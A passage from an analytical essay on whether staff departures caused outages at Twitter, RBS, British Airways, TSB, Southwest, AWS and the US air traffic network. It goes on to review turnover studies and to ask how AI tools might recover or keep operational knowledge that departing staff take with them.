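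This incident is the strongest case for lost knowledge. The error message was about posting limits, so the people who had run the service would probably have suspected it at once, but they had left. The knowledge Twitter lost was mainly diagnostic. It is less clear that the old team would have prevented the deletion, since we don't know why the employee was working on that data or whether there were safeguards against mistakes. The backup worked even though the team had gone. The evidence comes from unnamed employees, and without recovery times for similar faults before the layoffs, we can't tell how many hours the departures added.

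A week later, an engineer released a change to a large share of users, causing an outage that ended when the company reversed the change. According to the New York Times, the engineer disregarded Twitter's practice of first trying changes on a small group, which suggests a lapse in discipline more than a lack of knowledge. A release system that enforced small trials would have prevented the outage regardless of who was on staff.

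In early 2023 Twitter was replacing its free API, which other programs used to read and post tweets, with a paid one. Platformer reported that only one site reliability engineer was working on the project. On March 6 that engineer made a configuration change that broke the API and, with it, many of the company's internal tools. Twitter needed all morning to repair it.

There is no evidence that anyone who had left knew this particular change was dangerous, so the outage fails the first part of the attribution test. It fits thin staffing much better, because a second engineer, even one hired the month before, could have checked the change. Musk called the code "extremely brittle" and wanted to rewrite it completely. One employee similarly blamed technical problems that Twitter had put off fixing before the takeover. Both explanations are versions of the neglect view. Platformer adds that few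 knowledgeable workers were on hand to restore service, which may have prolonged the outage.

### Missing owners and missing records

Some of the damage was less visible than outages. In 2023 Musk's company tried to end a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the Justice Department opposed it. According to the department's filing, as described by Morris (2023), about half of the company's security controls and 37% of its privacy controls no longer had an owner, meaning a person responsible for making sure they worked. Controls are safeguards, such as limits on who can see users' data. According to a passage quoted by Quartz, nearly every employee the FTC identified as a point person for privacy or data security left before it could interview them. MLex's *Musk's conduct in spotlight of US FTC privacy probe of X* reported that the chief privacy officer told the FTC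 he had lost about half his team, 15 or 16 people, within weeks.

The filing is one side's argument in a lawsuit, though it draws on sworn testimony from former executives. Some of Twitter's systems also lacked owners before Musk bought the company. Zatko's complaint described the scripts that blocked spam accounts as largely unowned. But losing the owners of so many controls at once seriously damages transactive memory, because the people who stay no longer know whom to ask. The controls may have kept working without owners, but nobody had the job of noticing if they stopped.

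The remaining staff turned to written records. One employee described overstretched teams as "code archaeologists" who dug through unfamiliar programs to find out what the code did. Another wrote that after colleagues left, searching for an error message in Slack, the company's chat system, had solved the problem 99% of the time. In February 2023 someone at Twitter shut Slack off for several days, and when it came back, the company had archived thousands of old channels. The chat logs had been replacing some of what the departed engineers knew, until management made them harder to use. Turnover did not cause this second loss, and Twitter could easily have avoided it by keeping the channels open.

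### Outage counts before and after

NetBlocks, which tracks internet disruptions, counted at least four widespread Twitter outages in February 2023, compared with nine in all of 2022. If outages happened at random at the 2022 rate of 0.75 a month, a given month would have four or more less than 1% of the time. February was probably chosen because it was bad, but the chance of at least one such month in the four months from November to February would still be only about 3%. The increase is therefore probably real, although this calculation doesn't account for the fact that one outage can make another more likely. The 2022 total includes two months under Musk, so the comparison slightly understates the change.

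The counts don't measure how long each outage lasted or how many people it affected. They also depend on the definition of an outage, since Platformer lists only three for the same February. There is some evidence that Twitter also got slower from December 2022, especially at busy times such as the Super Bowl. It comes from Singlepane, a startup that monitors websites from outside, and Twitter engineers told Platformer that the data matched what they saw internally.

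An expert quoted in TechRepublic's *What Twitter's outage says about (over) zealous downsizing* compared Twitter to a sports team that fires its conditioning coach and nutritionist, then plays well the next week but worse a month later. The outages of early 2023 fit that prediction, and Semafor reported another in April. A continued decline should have made the site unusable within a few years, but it remained usable.

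The site, which Musk renamed X, still has outages. In March 2025 tens of thousands of users reported problems, which Musk blamed on a "massive cyberattack," according to Fortune (2025). AFP's *X hit by 'international outages', monitors say* (2026) notes that NetBlocks reported international outages on February 1, 9 and 16, 2026. On the 16th, users sent more than 40,000 complaints to the tracking site Downdetector, according to International Business Times. Three outages in 16 days is close to the pace of February 2023, but a few weeks of outages can't establish a trend over three years. It would also be hard to blame the 2026 outages on the 2022 departures, because the staff had had more than three years to relearn the system or replace parts of it.

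### Everything else that changed

Besides laying off staff, Musk reduced spending on servers and ordered cuts to cloud services within little more than two months, according to Woo and Holmes in *Musk's Server Cuts at Twitter Could Inspire Other CEOs*. Closing the Sacramento data center removed spare capacity that could have masked mistakes. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that three people familiar with Twitter's systems thought the center could have helped limit the December outage. Even a fully staffed company might have had more outages after losing a data center.

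The company was also launching features quickly and accepting more risk. One employee told Platformer that projects used to get stuck in committees and that staff were now generally free to try improvements, but that moving so fast could have unintended consequences. More changes create more chances to break something, however well staff know the systems. Lower traffic may have made the site easier to run, since one study found that US usage had fallen by almost 9% since the takeover.

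The site's survival also doesn't show that the people who left were unnecessary. Some had built the automation that kept it running, and many others did work, such as protecting privacy, that outage counts don't measure. Twitter's internal incident tracker would be much better evidence. It has recorded the severity of failures since 2012, so an investigator with access could compare how long similar faults lasted before and after November 2022, and check whether recovery slowed most in areas that had lost whole teams.

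## Outsourcing, staff cuts and outages at banks, airlines and cloud providers

Unions and former employees often blame large outages on earlier job cuts, as some former Twitter engineers did. People made the same or a similar complaint after most of six well-known failures between 2012 and 2026, at two British banks, two airlines, Amazon's cloud business and the US air traffic network. None of the six passes the attribution test on the public evidence. Official inquiries mainly blamed untested changes and weak supervision of suppliers, but they rarely examined who had left, so they don't rule out lost knowledge as a contributing cause.

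### Royal Bank of Scotland's batch scheduler

A large bank updates its accounts overnight by running thousands of interdependent jobs, which a program called a batch scheduler starts in the right order. On June 17, 2012, technicians at Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) upgraded the bank's scheduler. They noticed problems, and two days later they went back to the old version without first testing the change. The two versions were incompatible, and the scheduler could no longer run the jobs properly. Each day's balances start from the previous day's, so the backlog grew. The failure affected more than 6.5 million customers in the UK, and some of those at Ulster Bank, which shared the system, had trouble for weeks.

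The union Unite pointed to the thousands of jobs RBS had cut since its government rescue in 2008. The Register, a technology news site, reported that an inexperienced operator had wiped the whole queue of waiting jobs while removing the upgrade. It also found that RBS had advertised in India a few months earlier for people who knew this scheduler. The chief executive, Stephen Hester, denied that outsourcing was to blame and told Parliament's Treasury Committee that a team in Edinburgh managed and operated the system. His statement does not rule out a loss of expertise, since the Edinburgh team could also have lost experienced members.

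In November 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined RBS £42 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £14 million. In its final notice, the FCA blamed inadequate testing and poor management of IT risk. It rejected the idea that RBS had spent too little, since the bank was spending over £1 billion a year on its IT infrastructure. Hester's successor, Ross McEwan, had said after another outage in 2013 that the bank had failed to invest properly in its systems for decades. Both could be right, because a bank can spend heavily on maintaining old systems.

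Lost knowledge more plausibly lengthened the recovery than caused the outage. If The Register's account is right, staff had to rebuild the queue, and people who knew the order of the jobs by heart would have done this faster, though the regulators did not measure by how much. A veteran operator might well have insisted on a test before removing the upgrade. But nobody has produced a message or repair record showing that someone who had left knew the versions were incompatible, and a newcomer could also have discovered this by testing on a copy of the system.

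### British Airways' power failure

On May 27, 2017, British Airways lost power at a data center near Heathrow and canceled hundreds of flights over a holiday weekend, disrupting about 75,000 passengers. In a leaked email, the head of IT at its parent company, IAG, wrote that someone had overridden the backup power supply, which cut off the whole building. A few minutes later, the power came back in an uncontrolled way and damaged equipment. Willie Walsh, IAG's chief executive, said he could understand someone disconnecting the supply by mistake, but not reconnecting it.

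The GMB union said the airline could have avoided the disruption if it had not made hundreds of IT staff redundant in 2016 and moved their work to India. Alex Cruz, the airline's chief executive, replied that the failure was in a local data center and that local staff had dealt with it. There was no official inquiry into the cause, but IAG commissioned its own investigation.

Cruz's account of how the outage began is more convincing than the union's. The work moved to India was mostly running and supporting software, and the people who lost it would not have been switching the building's power. The union's claim is stronger on why service took days to return to normal. To restart hundreds of coupled systems after a sudden loss of power, staff need to know which system has to start first and which will start with old data, the kind of knowledge Ruth had about one job. The departed staff probably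 had some of this knowledge, but to show that its absence mattered, an investigator would need the recovery log, showing where the new team got stuck and what it was missing.

### TSB's move to a new platform

After separating from Lloyds Banking Group, TSB continued to rent Lloyds' computer systems. In April 2018 it moved 5.2 million customers to a new platform built and run by SABIS, a sister company in the Spanish group that now owned TSB. The customers' data transferred successfully, but the platform did not work properly. Many customers were locked out of their accounts, some saw other people's details, and the bank did not return to normal until December.

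TSB apologized and called in IBM, and its chief executive, Paul Pester, left in September. The board commissioned an independent inquiry from the law firm Slaughter and May, which reported in November 2019. The lawyers found that neither the platform nor SABIS had been ready. SABIS had run performance tests on only one of the two data centers, although both would carry live traffic. The board had accepted a new timetable without asking why it was realistic, even though some of the work was many months late.

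In December 2022 the two regulators fined the bank £48.65 million for managing operational risk poorly, including the risk from outsourcing. Four months later the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure the bank supervised SABIS properly.

Outsourcing was therefore a cause, but it did not drive out people with experience of running the new platform for millions of British customers, because nobody had done that yet. The people who best understood the old platform worked for Lloyds, and TSB had chosen to stop relying on them. A full test of both data centers would have given the bank some of the missing knowledge before customers started using the new platform.

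### Southwest's crew schedules

In late December 2022 a winter storm disrupted every large US airline. Most recovered within days, but Southwest canceled nearly 17,000 flights over ten days and stranded about two million passengers. Its crew-scheduling software was designed to repair schedules for future flights, but cancellations came so fast that those flights were already in the past by the time it produced a solution. Employees then matched crews to planes by hand, while pilots and flight attendants waited on the phone for hours to report where they were.

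A widely shared post by Larry Lonero, a veteran pilot, blamed a loss of operational knowledge at the top of Southwest, where he said people from finance had replaced leaders who understood flying. The pilots' union focused on technology, having complained about the scheduling system for years. Its president had warned weeks earlier that one bad storm could cause a meltdown over the holidays. Southwest's chief operating officer, Andrew Watterson, admitted to a Senate committee that the airline had not been ready for such severe weather. The airline bought better de-icing equipment and updated the software. A year later, the Department of Transportation imposed a $140 million penalty for how Southwest had treated its passengers, so the penalty does not establish what caused the breakdown.

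This is the clearest case for the neglect view. The union could name in advance the upgrade that the airline had put off, and a better system would have shortened the disruption. The people who knew about the weakness were still employed and were publicly pointing it out.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other organizations. On October 19 and 20, 2025, a failure in its Northern Virginia region disrupted thousands of websites and apps for over 14 hours. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the failure began with DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services depend on.

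Computers find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory that gives the numerical addresses belonging to a name. Those addresses change constantly, so Amazon updates them automatically. A program called the Planner keeps drawing up new lists of addresses, or plans. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to put the latest plan into the directory, so that one can fail without stopping the updates. The fault was a race condition, meaning that it appeared only when two processes happened to act in an unlucky order:

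1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began applying it. It then met unusually long delays and did not check again.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of the latest.
3. The slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor, having finished, deleted plans much older than its own. One of these was the plan that had just come back into use, so every address for DynamoDB disappeared.

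The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to restore the addresses by hand. They had identified DNS as the source by 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes after the failure began, and finished restoring the records at 2:25 a.m.

Most of the outage came after the database recovered. EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, keeps a "lease" on each physical machine and has to renew it regularly. Many leases had expired while the database was down. When the database came back, EC2's management program tried to renew so many leases at once that the attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. AWS writes that this situation had "no established operational recovery procedure." Engineers tried several remedies before they began restarting selected machines at 4:14. All the leases were back by 5:28, but the backlog caused network problems for hours.

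Soon after the AWS outage, Corey Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, blamed it in The Register on the loss of experienced staff. He argued that a company can hire people who understand DNS, but not people who remember which unrelated system to check when DNS misbehaves. He cited more than 27,000 layoffs at Amazon since 2022 and leaked figures suggesting that the company had wanted to keep most of the employees who left. He also recalled that Justin Garrison, an engineer who left AWS in 2023, had predicted more large outages. His main evidence from the night of the outage was that AWS took about 75 minutes to narrow the problem to one service.

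That figure came from the company's public status updates. According to the later timeline, engineers found the DNS fault in 50 minutes. Neither number means much without the times for similar faults in earlier years. Garrison did make his prediction before the failure, but it was about outages in general and does not show that he or anyone else knew about this race condition.

Gavin McCullagh, a senior principal engineer at Amazon who helped resolve the outage from start to finish, gave the other side in an interview with the Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers. In *How AWS deals with a major outage*, he describes rapid triage of two simultaneous problems and traces the trouble to unlucky and unexpected contention between the three Enactors. Improvements that AWS made after a major outage in 2023 reportedly helped contain the new one. If so, Amazon's systems retained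 at least one lesson from the earlier outage, regardless of who had left since. McCullagh still works for Amazon and has reason to defend it, but unlike Quinn, he was there during the outage.

In an earlier issue of the newsletter, *What caused the large AWS outage?*, Gergely thought it easy to foresee that one Enactor might get far ahead of the others, and asked whether it had happened before. The answer could settle the dispute. If an engineer had dealt with an earlier case and then left, that would supply the missing first step in Quinn's argument. If October 2025 was the first time, AWS had probably not lost anyone with experience of the problem.

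Lost knowledge is more likely to have mattered in the nearly two hours after 2:25, when engineers had no procedure for EC2 and tried one remedy after another. Someone who had seen the lease system jam before might have gone straight to the restarts. No such person has come forward, and AWS's response is to test the recovery process regularly, which would help new and veteran staff alike. Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts eight days after the outage, so those cuts can't have caused it.

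### The air traffic ground stop of November 13, 2026

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on November 13, 2026, communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 US centers that direct planes between airports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m., the longest such stop since the attacks of September 11, 2001. The FAA counted about 12,462 canceled flights, though not all were a direct result (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). It found no sign of a cyberattack.

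The contractor L3Harris owns the network and has run it since 2002. L3Harris had been installing a new device at a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of a project to replace copper lines with fiber. About 1,000 connection attempts then flooded the network every four to five seconds and overwhelmed its old equipment. The network stabilized after L3Harris blocked two sites, El Dorado and a radar installation in Amarillo, Texas.

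The companies disagree about the cause. L3Harris blames "an incompatibility between two different types of network routers," made worse by the recent switch to fiber, and has asked the router's manufacturer for a software change. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), whose subsidiary Juniper made the new device, says the device is not a router and worked exactly as the installer had configured it. HPE also says the requested software change is not for one of its products. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, reports both accounts and notes that Cisco, which made the old routers, would not comment.

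The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told a House committee on December 1 that a bad installation and a bad configuration had exposed a "design flaw." Neither the FAA nor L3Harris had noticed the flaw until three elements combined, which is understandable because 68 similar installations had caused no trouble. AP's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026) adds that the fiber line itself was flawed. If Bedford is right about the design, the ground stop is another example of what SNAFUcatchers call dark debt, and the knowledge that would have prevented it did not exist.

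#### Who was watching the contractor

Bedford has said that an FAA technician monitored the work and that there was a risk assessment beforehand. Sources who spoke to CNN's René Marsh deny that the technician monitored the work. They said he let the L3Harris engineer into the building and then did his own work without knowing exactly what the engineer was doing, according to an extract posted by lamplighter (2026), in *Sources Dispute FAA's Account of Oversight*. One said that he "was only there to unlock the door." The sources also said this hands-off arrangement was a recent change. Schlappig (2026), in *FAA Technician Only Unlocked The Door*, dates it to a March 2025 FAA policy that reduced oversight.

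The technicians' union, PASS (2026), said its members had no part in the upgrade. In the past, it said, FAA employees assessed the risks of such work and coordinated it with the contractor. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, has since conceded that his department must oversee its contractors more closely, according to ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026). *In its rush to upgrade air traffic control* (Terpstra, 2026) reports that there had been warnings for months that the FAA was upgrading too fast and with too little coordination.

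A technician who was watching could hardly have foreseen a flaw nobody knew about, but might have helped find it sooner. Duffy complained that L3Harris took too long to find and isolate the device. Someone who knew that new equipment had just gone live in El Dorado could have told the people looking for the source of the flood. In that case, the FAA's mistake resembles not asking Tom while he still worked there, because the agency had stopped including people who could have helped.

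#### The router failure of 2009

The same network had a similar failure in 2009, which delayed 820 flights. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that a technician from Harris, which later became L3Harris, had set up a router incorrectly. *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter* (Funk, 2026) reports that the technician was doing the same kind of work, installing new fiber lines.

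It is unclear whether the company forgot its lesson as people left over the next 17 years. L3Harris has not said how many of those who dealt with the 2009 failure were still there, and Funk describes the installer in El Dorado as an experienced technician. The two faults may also differ, because investigators in 2009 found a simple error, whereas Bedford describes a combination of three things. Matthew Hampton, a former assistant inspector general, told Funk that the FAA has long been poor at overseeing contractors, so the change in 2025 seems less likely to be the start of the problem than CNN's sources suggest.

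#### Whether anyone ties it to departed staff

The FAA, L3Harris, HPE and PASS do not link the ground stop to staff departures in their accounts of the cause. PASS comes closest, saying that the technician workforce is understaffed and that the FAA has made little progress on a May 2026 plan to add at least 750 certified technicians by 2030 and hire replacements before experienced staff retire. But it gives this as a reason to train and involve its members.

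*Fact or Fiction* (Rozzen, 2026) examines a social media post claiming that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had fired 400 technicians who maintained critical navigation systems. The number probably goes back to February 2025, when the FAA dismissed just under 400 probationary employees, by Duffy's count. Most were new to their jobs, and they held many kinds of post. The buyouts that followed are a more serious concern, because they attract people near retirement. By May 2025, more than 2,700 FAA employees had said they wanted one, as Katz (2025) reported in *The Trump administration is staffing up parts of FAA*. However, nobody has identified any of them as having knowledge that L3Harris needed on November 13.

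Tim Allen, a principal engineer at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related* (2026) that enthusiasm for AI connects a cluster of outages, including those at Microsoft 365, Chase, Wells Fargo, Amtrak, Apple and the National Security Agency. In his view, executives are cutting staff and relying on AI-written code, officials have weakened the country's security, and engineers' skills are declining. He admits that he has approved code he should have reviewed more thoroughly.

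The ground stop is a poor example of this risk, though Allen may be right that some companies are taking it. The dispute is over how old and new network equipment was configured, and neither the companies nor the FAA has mentioned AI-written code. A cluster of outages within a few weeks is also weaker evidence of a common cause than it seems. Nine large British banks and building societies reported 158 IT failures to Parliament's Treasury Committee for January 2023 to February 2025, or about six a month. Most such failures get little attention until a spectacular one prompts journalists and readers to look for more.

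### The six outages under the attribution test

| Outage | Did someone hold the relevant knowledge? | Had that person left? | Would it have prevented or shortened the failure? | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBS, 2012 | Plausible for rebuilding the job queue, but undocumented | Some staff had, but no one identified | Possibly shortened | Removing an upgrade without a test |
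| British Airways, 2017 | Plausible for restarting the systems, but undocumented | Yes, hundreds of IT staff | Possibly shortened | Mishandled power supply |
| TSB, 2018 | No, the platform was new | Not applicable | Not applicable | Incomplete testing and poor supervision of the supplier |
| Southwest, 2022 | Yes, the union knew of the weakness | No | Only if managers had acted on it | Overdue software upgrade and weak winter preparation |
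| AWS, 2025 | Not shown | Many staff had, but no one identified | Possibly shortened the EC2 phase | Hidden race condition and no recovery procedure |
| Air traffic network, 2026 | Not for the design flaw | No one identified | Closer monitoring might have shortened it | Faulty installation, a design flaw and disputed oversight |

The open question about the outages at RBS, British Airways and AWS is how long recovery took, rather than why the failures began. Critics of layoffs usually claim that the outages would never have happened if staff had stayed, which is harder to support than the claim that losing them slowed recovery. Recovery logs would help test the second claim.

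### What statistical studies can add

Famous outages are a biased sample because companies that cut IT staff without trouble don't make the news. Even a perfect investigation of all six failures would therefore not show how much a layoff raises the risk of an outage. Measuring that would require comparing many employers over several years, with records of both staffing and failures. There seems to be no such study of computer operations. The closest are the conflicting studies of departures and defects at Avaya and Google.

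Factories provide better data on the effects of turnover. In *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover*, Moon, Loyalka and colleagues (2022) followed nearly 50 million mobile devices made by one manufacturer in China through an average of four years of customer use. Workers tended to quit just after payday. Devices made in the weeks just after payday were 10.2% more likely to fail than those made in the weeks just before it, when few people quit. In other weeks, devices from assembly lines with higher turnover failed about 2% to 3% more often.

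The study is persuasive because the paydays followed a calendar, not the state of the factory's budget or equipment, although workers may also be more distracted just after they are paid. It also confirms that damage from turnover can stay hidden for a long time, since the devices had passed the factory's inspections. But an assembly worker's job takes only days or weeks to learn, so the extra failures probably came from gaps on the line and inexperienced replacements. This is closer to the dilution López and Suñé saw among the cod cutters than to the loss of knowledge that only one person had.

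Strikes can help separate the effect of having fewer staff from the effect of losing what they know, because an employer can hire replacements but they won't know the workplace as well. *Do Strikes Kill?* (Gruber and Kleiner, 2012) examined two decades of nurses' strikes in New York State and found that patients admitted during a strike were about 18% more likely to die in the hospital. Hospitals that hired replacement nurses did no better. This is consistent with nurses depending on knowledge of their own hospital's equipment, routines and colleagues, but it is not conclusive, because the hospitals that hired replacements may have been those that expected the most trouble.

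Anger is another possible link between job cuts and failures. In *Strikes, Scabs, and Tread Separations* (2004), Krueger and Mas examined defective Firestone tires from a plant in Decatur, Illinois, that had a bitter labor dispute. Defects were especially common around the time the company demanded concessions and again later, when returning strikers worked beside their replacements. If inexperience were the main cause, defects should have peaked while the replacements were running the plant. Layoffs also leave resentful people working next to newcomers, so a rise in failures afterward need not be due to lost knowledge.

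Some of the best evidence on outsourcing comes from hospital cleaning. Toffolutti, Reeves and colleagues (2017) compared 126 English hospital trusts in *Outsourcing cleaning services increases MRSA incidence*. Trusts that outsourced their cleaning had roughly 50% more infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. They also had fewer cleaners per bed, which may explain the difference without any loss of skill. The trusts chose whether to outsource, and those under financial pressure may have had other problems.

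British regulators could run a comparable study of banks. Banks already report serious IT failures to them, and the regulators could also ask for the dates of layoffs and outsourcing contracts. They should compare recovery times as well as the number of outages, since a bank that freezes changes to its systems after layoffs may have fewer outages for a while.

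## Whether AI can recover and keep operational knowledge

An AI model with access to the right files could probably have recovered most of what Ruth's employer lost. The payment program's code contains the name of the file it reads, and another team's export program writes a file with that name. System logs show that the export often finishes after 2:30. A model could work out from these facts that the payment job must not start at 2:00, although nobody had written this down. It could do so years after Ruth left, even if no one had interviewed her.

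People rarely do such a search, because reading another team's code takes days and usually turns up nothing of interest. A model can read all of it in an afternoon and repeat the search after every change. This should help most with what Collins calls relational knowledge, which people left unrecorded only because of circumstances and often leaves traces in files.

Someone still has to give the model access to both teams' files and ask it the question. Ruth's successor saw ninety idle minutes and had no reason to ask. A company could avoid this problem by having a model check every proposed schedule change. The benefit would depend on how well models read old code, record what people know while they work, and diagnose failures as they happen.

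### Reading and translating old code

A COBOL system includes job scripts, which list the programs in each night's run and the files they use, and shared data definitions. To document such a system, a team usually uses ordinary software to map which programs call each other or share files. An AI model then describes in plain English what each piece of code does, for example that it rejects a claim if the applicant earned too little in the past year. Programmers who know the system check the descriptions. If the aim is to replace the old code, the model also rewrites each piece in a newer language such as Java.

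Nobody can tell by reading whether two programs of a million lines behave alike, so the team runs both on the same past transactions and compares the results to the cent. Differences often come from arithmetic. COBOL normally cuts off extra decimal places, turning $10.666 into $10.66, while a new program may round it to $10.67. After that test, a cautious team runs both programs on live data for some weeks and relies on the old one until the results agree. For small pieces of code, the team may be able to prove mathematically that the two versions are equivalent.

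These comparisons cover only the situations in the sample. Suppose a rule applies to one claim in 100,000. A random sample of 50,000 past claims has a 61% chance of containing none (0.99999^50,000). A sample of a million would almost certainly include some, but claims from March, however many there are, can't test a rule that applies only at the end of the year.

A faithful translation also keeps the old program's faults. In COBOL, storing 1,200 in a three-digit field like Connecticut's typically leaves 200. Before 2020 no benefit was large enough to reach the limit, so translations with and without it would have passed the same tests. Similarly, a new version of Ruth's program could match the original in every comparison and still pay closed accounts when the supplier file is late.

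Testing the code is not enough if the data can also change. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote on how far people can rely on software, Shaw (2026) describes the July 2024 failure at the security company CrowdStrike, when a flawed configuration file crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. By Shaw's account, the company first explained, in essence, that it had validated the code in February and had released only data that night.

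Shaw also summarizes several papers from a 2026 conference on software architecture, in which researchers used AI to work out a system's design from its code. The models largely succeeded in recovering the modules, their interactions and their dependencies, but largely failed to recover the abstractions, meaning the ideas that led the designers to divide the system up as they did. Shaw gives no success rates and does not single out COBOL.

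This is better news for operations than Shaw's gloomy tone suggests. Ruth's successor could have managed without knowing the payment program's design philosophy if he had known about one dependency. Someone who has to extend the program for ten years also needs the abstractions, which are close to what Naur called the program's theory.

### What the code leaves out

Shaw cites Steghöfer and Borg, who argue that domain knowledge and the reasons for a design will never be in the code, and that only humans can create meaningful abstractions of complex systems. "Never" is too strong, because programmers sometimes explain themselves in comments. In practice, the missing information matters more than whether only humans can create such abstractions. If several reasons could have led to the same 3:30 start, even a perfect reader can't tell from the schedule which one did.

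A model may still produce a plausible reason, such as that the payment job was waiting for a backup that ends at 3:15. If the company later moved the backup, Ruth's successor would feel safe moving the payment job too, whereas with no explanation he might have asked around first.

The table adds a few invented details to the payment example to show how far code and logs would take a model.

| What a successor needs to know | Can a model find it in code and logs? | Who or what else could supply it |
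|---|---|---|
| The payment job reads the supplier-records file | Yes, with access to both teams' programs | Ruth or Tom |
| The late export is the reason for the 3:30 start | The times suggest it but do not prove it | Ruth's messages to Tom |
| The bank will stop a wrong payment if someone calls before 9:00 | No | The bank contract, or whoever usually calls |
| A clerk in finance looks over the totals each morning | No | The clerk |
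| One old server fails to restart unless it has cooled down | Perhaps, from a pattern of failed restarts | The technician who looks after it |

Agreements with outsiders are especially easy to miss because one side may not know that the other relies on them. Shaw describes an engineer named Binns, who worked on software that measures wafers, the thin disks used to make chips. His component collected some data for internal use only. When he changed it to suit a new process, other users complained because they had come to depend on that data. Even fixing a bug could make those users' results wrong in the opposite direction if they had already compensated for it.

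A model reading only Binns's code would have found no sign of these users, but it could have found them if it also had access to their programs. A company can therefore reduce this problem by letting a model read all of its code, though it can rarely give the model access to its customers' and suppliers' code.

Some knowledge never reaches a computer. Shaw visited a chemical plant that had just installed a central control room, and the company was puzzled that the room gave it less control than expected. Experienced operators had been anticipating problems from a new smell, a change in sound or a whiff of oil as they walked through the plant. In the control room they no longer noticed these signs.

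Yuan (2026) argues in general terms in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* that current AI is strongest with what people have already expressed, while experts often sense trouble before any formal indicator shows it. Yuan proposes recording experts' judgments over long periods and having the experts correct the AI's interpretation of them. The paper is a vision paper and reports no data. A microphone beside a pump would be a simpler remedy, but someone first has to realize that the sound matters. Nobody at the Fogbank plant measured the impurity, so there was no record for a model to use.

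### Recording what people know while they work

The reasons for decisions are easier to capture while people are still discussing them. Shaw mentions Unblocked, a tool designed to reconstruct a software project's background from notes and conversations, but it needs access to all the internal discussions. Such a tool would have lost much of its material when Twitter archived thousands of Slack channels.

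*Hivemind* proposes capturing operational knowledge from employees' conversations with their AI assistants. Each assistant stores the decisions its user makes and the reasons they mention, and colleagues' assistants can search that store. Suppose Alice has trouble connecting a login system that Bob connected three months ago. Her assistant sends the question to Bob's, which returns his reasoning under his name without interrupting him. If Bob's store doesn't cover the question, his assistant can refer hers to another colleague's. This would automate part of a team's transactive memory, the directory of who knows what, which people tend to stop updating when they are busy.

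Each pair of colleagues must first agree on which subjects to share. A central server relays encrypted messages but stores none of the knowledge. This design is based on the theory that employees will share less if their employer can see everything they contribute, although *Hivemind* acknowledges that the evidence on monitoring is mixed.

By the proposal's own account, an assistant's memory holds only "residues" of tacit knowledge, the traces that surface while someone works with the AI. In Collins's terms, it can begin to capture relational knowledge, but not bodily skill or the collective knowledge of a community. It also can't capture anything a person never mentions to an assistant. The system can't help unless the person who has the knowledge, the person who needs it, or one of their assistants recognizes that it is relevant.

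Ruth would probably have benefited from such a system. She explained nothing in her incident ticket, but while tracing the fault she would likely have described the old file and the late export to her assistant to get help. In *Hivemind*, a departing employee's store becomes a read-only "ghost archive" that colleagues with permission can search for a set period. If that period had been six months, Ruth's archive would have expired a month before her successor moved the job.

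He might not have had permission either, since he and Ruth never worked there together and never agreed on what to share. Administrators can set up such agreements for a team, but *Hivemind* leaves it to future work to develop a procedure for handing archives to successors. For knowledge lost through departures, a central store seems the better choice, even if people contribute somewhat less to it. *Hivemind* itself notes that a central store stays available even when the employee is not.

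The system has passed nine scripted tests on a single machine with three invented users. In one test, a search about a "compound registry" found the answer in another user's store under "drug discovery," although the two names share no words. This would help teams like payments and supplier records, which may have different names for the same file. The tests show that the software works as designed, but they can't show whether busy people would use it or whether successors would find what they need.

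### Agents that expose gaps in written procedures

An AI agent can also help by failing to understand instructions that experienced staff find clear enough. Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026), in *DUCTILE*, describe a trial at GKN Aerospace, a maker of jet engine parts in Sweden. Its engineers regularly check whether a part can bear the loads that the engine's manufacturer has calculated. For the trial, the new load data differed from the previous set in four ways:

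- The file was in a different format.
- The units were imperial instead of metric.
- The labels for points on the part used "left" and "right" instead of "port" and "starboard."
- The manufacturer had asked for a correction that multiplied some of the forces by 1.04.

An ordinary script would have stopped at the new file format. With wrong units or a missing correction, it would have produced wrong answers without an error message, as the payment job did with its old file. The agent read the task description, the company's written procedure and the data, identified all four differences and wrote a program to handle them. GKN's existing tools still did the engineering calculations. One engineer delegated the whole task and another went through it step by step, and they got the same result.

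The agent then completed the same task correctly in ten out of ten independent runs. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *k* successes in a row is *p*^*k*, so after *k* straight successes we can say with 95% confidence that *p* is at least 0.05^(1/*k*). Ten successes therefore establish a rate of at least 74%. Establishing 90% would take 29 in a row, and 99% would take 299. Even a long run of successes on one task would be little evidence of how reliably the agent performs a different task.

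The preparation for the trial is more relevant to lost knowledge than the score. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues found that experienced engineers had been filling gaps in the written procedures from their own knowledge, so the company had to add the missing steps while the researchers were developing the agent. This resembles rehearsing a runbook with a newcomer, but a company can repeat it with an agent as often as it likes. However, the agent may guess a missing step correctly, which would leave the gap in the procedures. Someone who knows the work therefore has to read what the agent did while they are still at the company.

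The lead researcher works for GKN, and two engineers are too few to show how other engineers would do. *DUCTILE* also states that where knowledge is mostly tacit, the agent "has nothing to read."

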